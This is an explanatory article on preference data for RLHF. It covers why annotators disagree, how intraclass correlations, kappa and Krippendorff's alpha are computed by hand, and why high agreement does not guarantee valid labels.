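# Detecting subgroups of annotators in preference data, and whether agreement indices measure label quality

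## Preference labels and why annotators disagree

Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a person preferred, or how highly they rated each one. Companies that build chatbots pay people, called annotators (or "raters" in the statistical literature), to produce these records. They then use the records in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure that steers a language model towards answers people like. Annotators often disagree, sometimes through carelessness or chance, and sometimes because they want different things from a chatbot or hold different values.

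Statisticians have tools for both cases. Grouping models sort annotators who judge alike into subgroups, and agreement indices score a set of labels by how closely the annotators' judgements match. Much of this work developed around exam marking and medical diagnosis, where it is natural to assume that each essay or patient has a true score and that annotators who give a different one are mistaken. Preference data are a harder case because it is often unclear whether a true score exists.

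### From judgements to a reward model

Usually an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes a typical five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner. Annotators can also rank several answers at once, or rate each answer separately, for example from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one picked at random.

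Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs around a dollar or more in 2026, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. This is probably one reason why few items get more than a handful of human annotators. AI judges now supply many of the labels, though they have not replaced human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. Some datasets cannot show disagreement between annotators. PRISM, for which 1,500 participants from 75 countries judged answers from 21 models, was created to study how preferences vary between people, according to a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). But *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that no two PRISM participants ever rate the same item, because each conversation belongs to one person. HelpSteer2,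 another popular dataset, provides averaged scores with no record of who gave them.

With the labels in hand, the developer trains a reward model. This is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

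Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that an annotator will pick A. Rewards of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. In this example, it is about 0.37 if the annotator picked A and 1.17 if the annotator picked B. Once the penalties are as low as training can make them, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

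The formula has no term for who made the choice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that one answer has some fixed probability of beating another, and that disagreement is noise around it. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 60 choose A. The best-fitting reward difference is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. All 100 people might find the answers nearly equal and each choose A six times out of ten, or 60 might choose A every time and 40 choose B every time. The reward model is identical in both cases, and the chatbot learns to favour A. Nobody loses much in the first case, but in the second, 40 people get the answer they consistently dislike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from people who differ produces a score that depends on who was sampled and how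 the training procedure combined their comparisons, rather than a neutral "human preference".

### How much annotators disagree

MultiPref, the main dataset in Jha's study, is unusual in having several known annotators per item. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha found that even among the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two pairs chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

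That 9.2% may reflect a difference between expert and popular taste, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. Ignoring ties, if all four annotators wanted exactly the same thing and each independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, unanimous pairs would still contradict each other in about 9% of cases.

People often contradict their own earlier judgments. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged which of two chatbot answers to their own past queries was better, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, and outright reversals may have been rarer than these figures suggest,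 because a switch to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a similar estimate that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data (ambiguous or incomplete text), the task (vague guidelines, a confusing interface, too fine a scale) and the annotators (their values, background and mistakes). They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. This distinction matters more here than the source of disagreement, because the same cause can produce either kind. For example, a vague guideline may lead one annotator to apply their own interpretation consistently and another to change interpretation from item to item.

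### Five parts of a rating

A standard way to make the distinction exact is to write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + severity + annotator-by-item interaction + occasion error

Imagine a user who asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who has never repaid a loan. One answer is blunt and tells the user not to. The other is gentle and talks through the considerations. Ana, Ben and Carla rate both answers from 1 to 10, many times over, and their average ratings are these:

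| Annotator | Blunt answer | Gentle answer | Gentle minus blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Carla | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | +2 |

The overall mean is 6. The *item effect* is how far an answer's average lies from that mean, which is −1 for the blunt answer and +1 for the gentle one. *Severity* is an annotator's constant tendency to score everything lower or higher than others do, with negative numbers for harsher annotators. Ben averages 5 across the two answers and Carla 7, so Ben's severity is −1 and Carla's is +1. Ana's is zero. Carla's ratings are Ben's plus two, so they agree on which answer is better and by how much.

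The mean, the item effect and Ana's severity together predict a 5 for the blunt answer, but Ana gives it a 7. The extra 2 points are the *annotator-by-item interaction*, the stable difference between one person's rating of an item and the rating the other parts predict. Ana likes bluntness and would give the 7 again next month. *Occasion error* is whatever changes when the same person judges the same item again. If Ben usually gives the gentle answer a 7 but gives it a 6 on a Friday when he is tired, the missing point is occasion error.

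Some of these parts cancel in a comparison. When Ben chooses between two answers, the overall mean and his severity apply equally to both, so his choice depends only on the differences between the answers in item effect, interaction and occasion error. In this scheme, an annotator's harshness doesn't affect pairwise data, and two people who choose differently must differ in interaction, occasion error or both.

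Separating an annotator's taste from a passing mood requires repeated ratings. If Ana had rated the blunt answer only once, the extra 2 points could have come from either. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, therefore had almost a thousand participants rate every voice or face twice. For traits that listeners have to infer, such as trustworthiness, personal taste accounted for at least as much of the variation in voice ratings as shared impressions did. For gender, shared impressions clearly dominated. The study did not cover chatbot answers, but there is no obvious reason to expect taste to matter less when people judge advice.

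Many rating models have no separate term for taste. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (Mignemi and Manolopoulou, 2024) builds on one such model, which splits a rating into an item effect, an annotator effect (severity) and a residual. The residual would include both Ana's preference for bluntness and the errors Ben makes when he is tired on a Friday.

### When the interaction is a mistake

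Suppose the user had instead asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but Ana believes it is and marks the correct answer down by 2 points every time. In the ratings, this looks exactly like a taste for bluntness, because both are stable, personal and repeatable. Ana is wrong, though, so a developer who wants accurate answers should treat her departure as error, however consistent it is. The two cases can't be distinguished by arithmetic, because someone has to decide from outside the data whether the question has a right answer.

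For some questions, the personal part of a rating is the information being collected. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018), students rated photographs twice on one of several traits. For how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked, two students' ratings correlated at 0.79 on average, close to the 0.87 correlation between a student's own first and second ratings. For dominance the figures were 0.37 and 0.62, so students agreed with themselves a good deal more than with each other. One group rated how much each face resembled their own mother or father. Agreement between students fell to 0.08 because they have different parents, and averaging their ratings would not show which face looks most like any one student's parent.

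Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose sorting tasks by this criterion. Tasks with an observable answer, such as counting the words in a document, are at one end, and annotators should resolve their disagreements about them. Tasks that call on a person's own beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language, are at the other end, and disagreement about them is worth keeping. Image classification falls in between, because clear guidelines help but some pictures are ambiguous. Kraus and Kroll add that subjective tasks contain mistakes too, so not every label should be kept. A single chatbot answer can belong at both ends. A reply about a medicine may get the dose wrong and also take a tone that some people find cold, and a single "B is better" covers both judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers the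 possibility that some choices don't express a settled preference at all.

### Estimating the parts

Ben's severity has to be estimated from his ratings, and a few ratings are weak evidence. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with two distributions. The *prior* describes which values are plausible before the data come in, and the *posterior* describes which values remain plausible afterwards. Suppose that severities typically fall within about a point of zero (a standard deviation of 1), and that single ratings scatter around an annotator's usual level with a standard deviation of 2. Ben's first four ratings average 2 points below what others gave the same answers. The posterior for his severity then centres on −1, halfway between the observed gap and the prior's centre at zero. If the gap is still 2 points after 36 ratings, the posterior centres on −1.8, because the prior has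 less influence as the number of ratings grows.

A *hierarchical model* estimates the prior from the data. It treats all the annotators as draws from one population, estimates from their ratings how widely severity varies, and uses that spread when estimating each person's severity. If an annotator has given few ratings, the estimate relies heavily on the other annotators' ratings, but with many ratings it depends mostly on the annotator's own. Xu and Jurgens report that this compromise, which they call partial pooling, has done better than either ignoring the differences between annotators or fitting each one separately.

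Most rating models assume that annotators' harshness follows a bell curve. Mignemi and Manolopoulou object that a bell curve has one peak, while real annotators may form clusters. If half of them are one point too harsh and the other half one point too lenient, the bell curve peaks at zero, where there are hardly any annotators, and the model pulls its estimates for both groups towards zero. They propose a Dirichlet process mixture instead, which sorts annotators into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance.

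Two questions matter to a developer with conflicting labels. One is whether such a model can find real subgroups in preference data, such as people who share Ana's tastes or Ben's, and the other is whether agreement indices measure the quality of those labels. The best-known index, the intraclass correlation, is in its usual form the share of rating variance that comes from real differences between items, so Ana's taste lowers it just as Ben's tiredness does. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a team that tried to classify television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make its annotators agree. The annotators did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

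## How intraclass correlation and related indices are computed

In its usual form, an intraclass correlation (ICC) is a ratio of variances, where variance means the average squared distance from the mean:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

Suppose the item effects of chatbot answers have a variance of 4, annotators' severities have a variance of 1, and annotator-by-item interaction and occasion error together have a variance of 3. If everything except the item effects counts as error, the ICC is 4/8, or 0.5. Some forms of the ICC leave severity out of the error, which raises the result to 4/7, about 0.57.

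The same number is also a correlation. If we pick two annotators at random for each answer, their ratings share only the answer's item effect, so their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, equals the item variance of 4. Dividing that by the variance of a single rating, 8, gives a correlation of 0.5. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, the standard reference, define the ICC as this correlation and treat the variance ratio as a formula that often but not always gives the same value.

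An ordinary (Pearson) correlation relates measurements of different classes, such as attractiveness and career success (Field, 2005, *Intraclass Correlation*). Two ratings of one answer belong to the same class, so the correlation between such ratings is called an intraclass correlation (ICC). The two kinds of correlation can give different results. If one annotator rates four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and another rates them 4, 8, 12 and 16, the Pearson correlation is 1. The ICC is 0.8, even when the difference in the annotators' average ratings is ignored, because the second annotator's ratings are spread twice as widely.

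### One table worked by hand

Three annotators rate the same four answers:

| Answer | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The raters rank the answers in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, and differ only in severity. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) computes a *mean square* for each source of variation in the table. It adds up the squared distances from the relevant mean and divides by the degrees of freedom, the number of those distances that are free to vary.

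- **Items:** The answers' means lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the overall mean of 6. The squares add up to 20, and since each mean rests on three ratings, the total is 60. Four means have three degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 20.
- **Annotators:** The annotators' means lie 1, 0 and 1 points from 6. The squares add up to 2, or 8 after multiplying by the four answers. With two degrees of freedom, the mean square is 4.
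- **Error:** The answer's mean and the annotator's severity predict every rating exactly, so the mean square is 0.
- **Within items:** This mean square ignores who gave which rating. Around each answer's mean, the squared distances add up to 2, which makes 8 for the whole table. There are eight degrees of freedom, two per answer, so the mean square is 1.

Shrout and Fleiss described three ICCs for single ratings and three for averages. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) lists more ICCs and uses different names, and papers now use both sets of names. In the formulas below, I, A and E are the mean squares for items, annotators and error, W is the mean square within items, k is the number of annotators and n is the number of items.

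| Form, for a single rating | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | (I − W) / (I + (k − 1)W) | 19/22 = 0.86 |
| Two-way, agreement | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + k(A − E)/n) | 20/23 = 0.87 |
| Two-way, consistency | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E) | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Consistency is perfect because these annotators differ only in severity, which it ignores. Agreement counts severity as error. The estimated item variance is 20/3, or 6.67, and the estimated severity variance is 4/4, or 1, so the agreement ICC is 6.67/7.67.

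The one-way form assumes that each answer had its own set of annotators. Some answers would then have drawn harsher annotators than others by chance, which would have widened the spread of the answers' means. The formula corrects for this by lowering the item variance from 6.67 to 6.33, which gives a correlation of 6.33/7.33. The correction is wrong here because the same annotators rated all four answers. Shrout and Fleiss warn that using the one-way form on such data underestimates the correlation.

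Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all three. Annotators do not differ much in severity if the results are nearly equal, but they do if consistency is clearly higher than agreement, as it is here.

### Choosing a form

How the developer collected the data determines whether to use a one-way or two-way form. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language annotation, assigns the one-way form to data in which a different random set of annotators rated each item. A two-way form needs annotators who rated several of the same items, because otherwise the developer cannot separate annotators' severity from the rest of the error.

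The choice between agreement and consistency depends on what the developer will do with the ratings. If the developer keeps only answers that score 7 or more, severity matters and agreement is the right index. In the worked table, the first annotator would keep one answer and the third would keep two. If the developer instead turns each annotator's ratings into comparisons, all three annotators produce the same winners, and consistency is enough. The statistician John Bartko argued in the 1970s that consistency is never an appropriate measure of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, using the example of a study in which a single judge does all the ratings, which are then correlated with another variable. The judge's harshness shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the correlation.

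Annotators can also be treated as "random", meaning a sample from a larger pool to which the ICC should generalize, or "fixed", meaning the only annotators of interest. For example, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) treated its three annotators as a fixed panel and reported consistency both for one rating and for the mean of three. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, point out that the arithmetic is the same either way for a given definition of agreement or consistency. The choice affects only the interpretation, since a result for a fixed panel can't be generalized to other annotators.

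Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that researchers should seldom if ever treat raters as fixed. The raters in a study are rarely all the people who could have done the job, and few projects can have everyone rate everything. If the raters were the whole population, it is unclear what the ICC would generalise to. This argument seems right for preference data, since a developer who hires 50 annotators this month will probably hire different ones next year.

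When the developer averages the ratings, Shrout and Fleiss give a formula for the fixed-panel form only under the assumption that there is no annotator-by-item interaction. Ana's taste for bluntness violates this assumption. Developers can't check the assumption in most datasets, because the error mean square combines interaction with occasion error unless annotators rate the same items again.

### Averaging over annotators

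Developers often average several people's ratings, which leaves the item variance alone and divides the error variance by the number of annotators, k. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average from the ICC of a single rating, R:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single rating has an ICC of 0.30, the average of three ratings has an ICC of 0.56, the average of ten 0.81, and the average of thirty 0.93. In the worked table, agreement rises from 0.87 for one annotator to 20/21, or 0.95, for the average of three.

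The Spearman-Brown formula fits the results in *Better Together*, a study in which up to 15 raters applied a grading rubric to intelligence reports. The ICC for an average of two raters was 0.498. From that figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen, and the observed values were 0.608 and 0.897. This is a weak test because the smaller groups came from the same 15 people, but it shows roughly how quickly reliability grows as raters are added.

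Averaged ratings can be reliable even when the individual raters are very unreliable. Shrout and Fleiss cite a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the warmth of 15 people. The researcher reported the reliability of the averages, 0.90, but not that of a single observer, which was below 0.30 (inverting the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.23), despite drawing conclusions about how single observers judge warmth. Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both figures in such cases. The difference also matters for reward models, because a developer may measure the reliability of a five-person average and then train on labels that each come from one person.

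More items cannot always make up for too few annotators. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks for emotional text in several languages, examined how reliably human ratings can distinguish the AI systems that wrote the text, so systems take the place of items in the numerator. With 290 test sentences, a reliability of 0.8 would require 27 annotators, and 0.9 would require 70. Three annotators could not reach 0.8 even with 500,000 sentences, because adding sentences does not average out an annotator's liking for a particular system's style.

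In large labelling projects, each item goes to a few annotators from a big pool, and the sets only partly overlap. One answer may then have had harsher annotators than another, so severity can affect even the ranking of the answers. For this reason, ten Hove and colleagues count part of the severity variance as error in the consistency index. With the variances from the worked table (6.67 for items and 1 for severity) and three annotators per answer, consistency for the averages is 1.00 if every answer has the same three annotators and 0.97 if any two answers have exactly one annotator in common. If they have none in common, consistency is 0.95, the same as agreement.

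If the number of annotators varies between items, ten Hove and colleagues replace k with the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the items with the fewest ratings. If half the items have two annotators and half have six, the harmonic mean is 3, while the ordinary mean is 4.

### When "ICC" means the opposite

All these forms require at least two annotators per item. With only one, a low rating could come from a poor answer or from a harsh annotator. Some authors who have this kind of data use the name "ICC" for a different ratio:

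ICC = annotator variance / (annotator variance + residual variance)

In *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis*, Mignemi, Calcagnì and colleagues (2023) consider student essays, each marked by one teacher. They define the intraclass correlation as the share of variance in marks due to teachers, with differences between the essays counted in the residual. This equals the correlation between two marks that the same teacher gives to different essays. A high value therefore means that a student's mark depends heavily on who did the marking, which is nearly the reverse of what a high value usually means.

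With the variances from the worked table, the usual ICC for agreement is 0.87 and the annotator version is 1/7.67, or 0.13. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, test sentences accounted for 7.3% of the variance and annotators for 29.1%, so an author could report an "ICC" of 0.07 or 0.29 from the same ratings. The same researcher may even use both senses. Mignemi and Manolopoulou use the term for the share due to the items. The safest check is which variance is in the numerator. Only the annotator version can be computed for PRISM, because no two participants rate the same item.

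### Kappa and alpha

When the labels are choices rather than scores, researchers more often use kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree if each chose independently at their usual rates. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of answers. Both choose A in 40 pairs and both choose B in 30. The first chooses A and the second B in 20 pairs, and the first chooses B and the second A in the other 10. They agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, so p_o is 0.70. The first annotator chooses A 60% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance they would both choose A in 30% of pairs and both choose B in 20%, which makes p_e 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

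Landis and Koch (1977) note in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* that kappa is closely related to the ICC. If A counts as 1 and B as 0 in the example, the two-way agreement formula gives 0.402. Scott's pi, an older index that calculates chance agreement from both annotators' pooled choices, gives 0.394, and the one-way ICC gives 0.398. Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that kappa and pi are both intraclass correlations, under different ANOVA models. The small differences in the example come from having only 100 pairs.

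For preference data, kappa usually adds little to the raw agreement rate. If the two answers appear in random order and ties aren't allowed, each position should win about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 0.5, and kappa is twice the raw agreement rate, minus one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.428, exactly as this formula predicts. *TaP* (2025) puts the agreement commonly reported for human preferences at 60% to 75%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.20 to 0.50.

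The chance correction matters much more when one label is very common. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had AI judges label legal answers. On one criterion, chance agreement was 50.1%, observed agreement was 99.9% and kappa was 0.998. On another, whether the source documents supported the answer, the judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but 86% of answers were labeled "fully supported". Judges who assigned that label at random 86% of the time would agree on about three-quarters of the answers, so kappa would be only about 0.37. *SpecEval* (2025) had the same problem when people judged whether chatbots had followed their developers' rules, because most responses had.

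Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole dataset. For numerical ratings, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. In the worked table, the three ratings of each answer differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, so D_o is the average of 1, 1 and 4, which is 2. D_e is the average squared difference between any two of the twelve ratings, which is 12.4, so alpha is 1 − 2/12.4, or 0.84.

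Hughes (2021) shows in *krippendorffsalpha* that with squared differences, alpha is the ICC of the one-way model. The alpha of 0.84 is slightly below the 0.86 from the ICC formula because the two estimate the total variance differently, which matters in a table with only four items. For choices between A and B, a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0. The 100 pairs above give an alpha of 0.397.

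Alpha's main practical advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, as long as an item has at least two ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reported alpha alongside a one-way ICC and a reliability figure from a model with a separate term for each annotator's severity. This is sensible because alpha and the one-way ICC both mix severity with the rest of the error.

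### The customary cut-offs

Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. AI researchers use these labels too. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) had people rate 80 sentences and reported an ICC of 0.953 for emotional tone, which it called excellent, and 0.858 for coherence, which it called good.

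The labels have little support. Koo and Li wrote their guideline for clinical researchers, in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, and took the cut-offs from a textbook by Portney and Watkins. They say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability and offer the cut-offs as a rule of thumb for studies with at least 30 varied items and three raters. A low ICC may only mean that the items were too similar. They also recommend applying the labels to the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, rather than to the single estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 would be rated excellent on its own, but the interval runs from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good to excellent".

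Other scales give different grades. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* reports that most authors follow Cicchetti and Sparrow, who rate an ICC of 0.75 as excellent. The usual labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who needed consistent terms to discuss one dataset on the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis and called their divisions "clearly arbitrary".

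| Value | Koo and Li (ICC) | Cicchetti and Sparrow (ICC) | Landis and Koch (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | poor | fair | moderate |
| 0.65 | moderate | good | substantial |
| 0.78 | good | excellent | substantial |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses another "conventional" scale, on which anything below 0.60 is poor to moderate. It reports ICCs of 0.575 and 0.774 for two OpenAI models that each scored the same answers 50 times. The 50 "raters" are repeated runs of one model, so the ICC measures occasion error, not whether different judges agree.

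The choice of form can matter even more than the choice of scale. Shrout and Fleiss applied all six of their forms to four judges' ratings of six targets. For a single rating, the ICC was 0.17 in the one-way form, 0.29 in the agreement form and 0.71 in the consistency form. For the average of the four judges, it was 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91. On Koo and Li's scale, the reliability of the same 24 ratings ranges from poor to excellent, depending on the form.

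## What an agreement index does and does not say about label quality

A developer who has picked a suitable index still has to interpret it. High agreement is usually taken to mean good labels. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who had managed a project calculated agreement and tried to make it high. Several doubted that high agreement showed the labels were correct, but the managers felt that outsiders wouldn't accept their data without it.

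### The case for agreement

The usual reading is sound when every item has one right answer and annotators make their mistakes independently. If two people choose differently between A and B, one must be wrong. Two annotators who disagree on 30% of pairs therefore have error rates that add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%, whatever caused the errors.

If the errors are also independent, the developer can estimate the accuracy itself. Two annotators who are each right with probability q agree when both are right or both are wrong:

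agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 82% then implies that each annotator is right 90% of the time, and agreement of 70% implies about 82%. (The formula also allows 10% and 18%, but annotators presumably do better than chance.)

Ratings have a similar limit. If the item effects are the true scores, the correlation between a single rating and the true score is the square root of the ICC. An ICC of 0.30 gives a correlation of 0.55. Averaging ten such ratings raises the ICC to 0.81 and the correlation to 0.90.

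Unreliable labels also limit how well anything else can match them. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about grant reviewers, whose low agreement limits how closely an AI model could reproduce their scores. But this limit is higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other. If their ICC is 0.40, a judge that made no errors would correlate at 0.63 with one reviewer and at 0.76 with the average of two. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40 on one of the three scales, while AI judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 or more. The study warns that this doesn't make the AI judges better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual error.

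Agreement also exposes careless work. Someone who clicks at random will agree with a careful colleague only as often as chance predicts, so the pair's kappa will be close to zero. *Counting on Consensus* lists vague instructions and too little training among the causes of low agreement, and a developer can check for both by rewriting the guidelines or retraining the annotators and then measuring again. Measuring agreement requires only a second annotation of each item, while checking accuracy directly requires knowing the right answers. There is little reason not to use agreement for a task like counting the words in a document.

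### Similar items lower the index

Even for such a task, the index depends on how much the items vary in quality. Suppose annotators rate chatbot answers with an error variance of 1. If the answers range from terrible to excellent and have an item variance of 4, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If a developer then drops the weaker answers and this cuts the item variance to 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. The annotators are as careful as before, but their reliability on Koo and Li's scale has gone from good to poor.

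This effect, called range restriction, has misled people about grant review. In 2018, Pier and colleagues had reviewers score 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. They estimated an ICC of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, and concluded that the reviewers did not agree at all. A later article cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

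In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) examined two sets of proposals that included low-quality ones. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) had three reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 5. The NIH had an average of 2.79 reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 9.

| | AIBS | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 72 | 2,076 |
| ICC, one reviewer (95% interval) | 0.37 (0.22–0.52) | 0.34 (0.31–0.37) |
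| ICC, average of three (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.46–0.76) | 0.61 (0.58–0.64) |

Erosheva and colleagues then ranked the proposals by average score and recalculated the ICC for only the best ones. In both datasets, the estimate fell to zero once they kept less than about 70% of the proposals. When they kept only the worst ones, it was zero once they kept less than about 45%.

These cut-offs probably overstate the problem, because the same scores were used to select the proposals and to calculate the ICC. Selecting on average scores narrows their spread more than selecting on true quality would. If quality and errors are both normally distributed and one reviewer's ICC is 0.34, keeping the top 70% by the average of three scores lowers the ICC to about 0.08, while keeping the top 70% by true quality lowers it only to about 0.20. The objection to the 2018 conclusion still holds, however. The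 25 funded proposals came from roughly the top 18%, and the same calculation gives an ICC of about 0.10 for the top 18% by true quality. That is inside the interval that Pier and colleagues reported, so reviewers of ordinary reliability could easily have produced their result.

An estimate of exactly zero can also result from the estimation method. The standard calculation subtracts the within-item mean square from the item mean square, and software reports zero if the result is negative. With two or three reviewers per proposal, the result can be negative by chance even when the proposals differ. Bayesian estimates on the NIH data were close to the standard ones but never exactly zero.

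As an alternative, Erosheva and colleagues discuss reporting the error variance itself, which describes how far apart the scores for a single proposal tend to be. In the chatbot example, this variance would be 1 both before and after the developer dropped the weaker answers.

For comparisons, agreement depends on how different the two answers in a pair are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators who choose independently will agree 79% of the time if the rewards differ by 2, but only 50.5% of the time if they differ by 0.2. A developer who compares two strong versions of the same chatbot should therefore expect agreement close to chance, even from excellent annotators.

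Kappa falls when one label is very common, as in the study of legal answers, even if the annotators are just as accurate. Suppose two annotators decide whether answers are safe, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of answers regardless of how many are safe, but kappa is 0.64 if half the answers are safe and only 0.25 if 95% are.

An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was still 0, because when one annotator accepts everything, chance agreement equals the other's acceptance rate, which was also 99.5%. The zero makes some sense, since a single rejection in 200 pairs gives almost no evidence about whether these annotators would notice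 a bad pair, but there is no evidence that they were careless either.

### Annotators can share a mistake

Annotators' errors are often correlated. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators may all misunderstand a concept, or follow an ambiguous instruction, in the same way. Their labels will then be reliable, in that they are repeatable, but not valid, because they don't measure what the developer wanted to measure.

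Suppose a developer wants annotators to rate the accuracy of answers, but all the annotators also give higher ratings to longer answers. Accuracy contributes a variance of 1 to the ratings, length contributes 3, and individual errors contribute 1. Length is unrelated to accuracy in this example. Because every annotator rewards length equally, it becomes part of the item effect, and the ICC is (1 + 3)/5, or 0.80. The correlation between a single rating and accuracy is only the square root of 1/5, about 0.45. With enough annotators, the reliability of the average rating would approach 1, but its correlation with accuracy would never rise above 0.50.

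Trying to raise agreement can make labels less valid. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. The researcher's team labelled longer stretches of text because this increased agreement. As a result, a reference that came up three times in one exchange counted only once, although the researcher thought the repetition would affect listeners. The team that classified violent television programmes made a similar trade-off to increase agreement.

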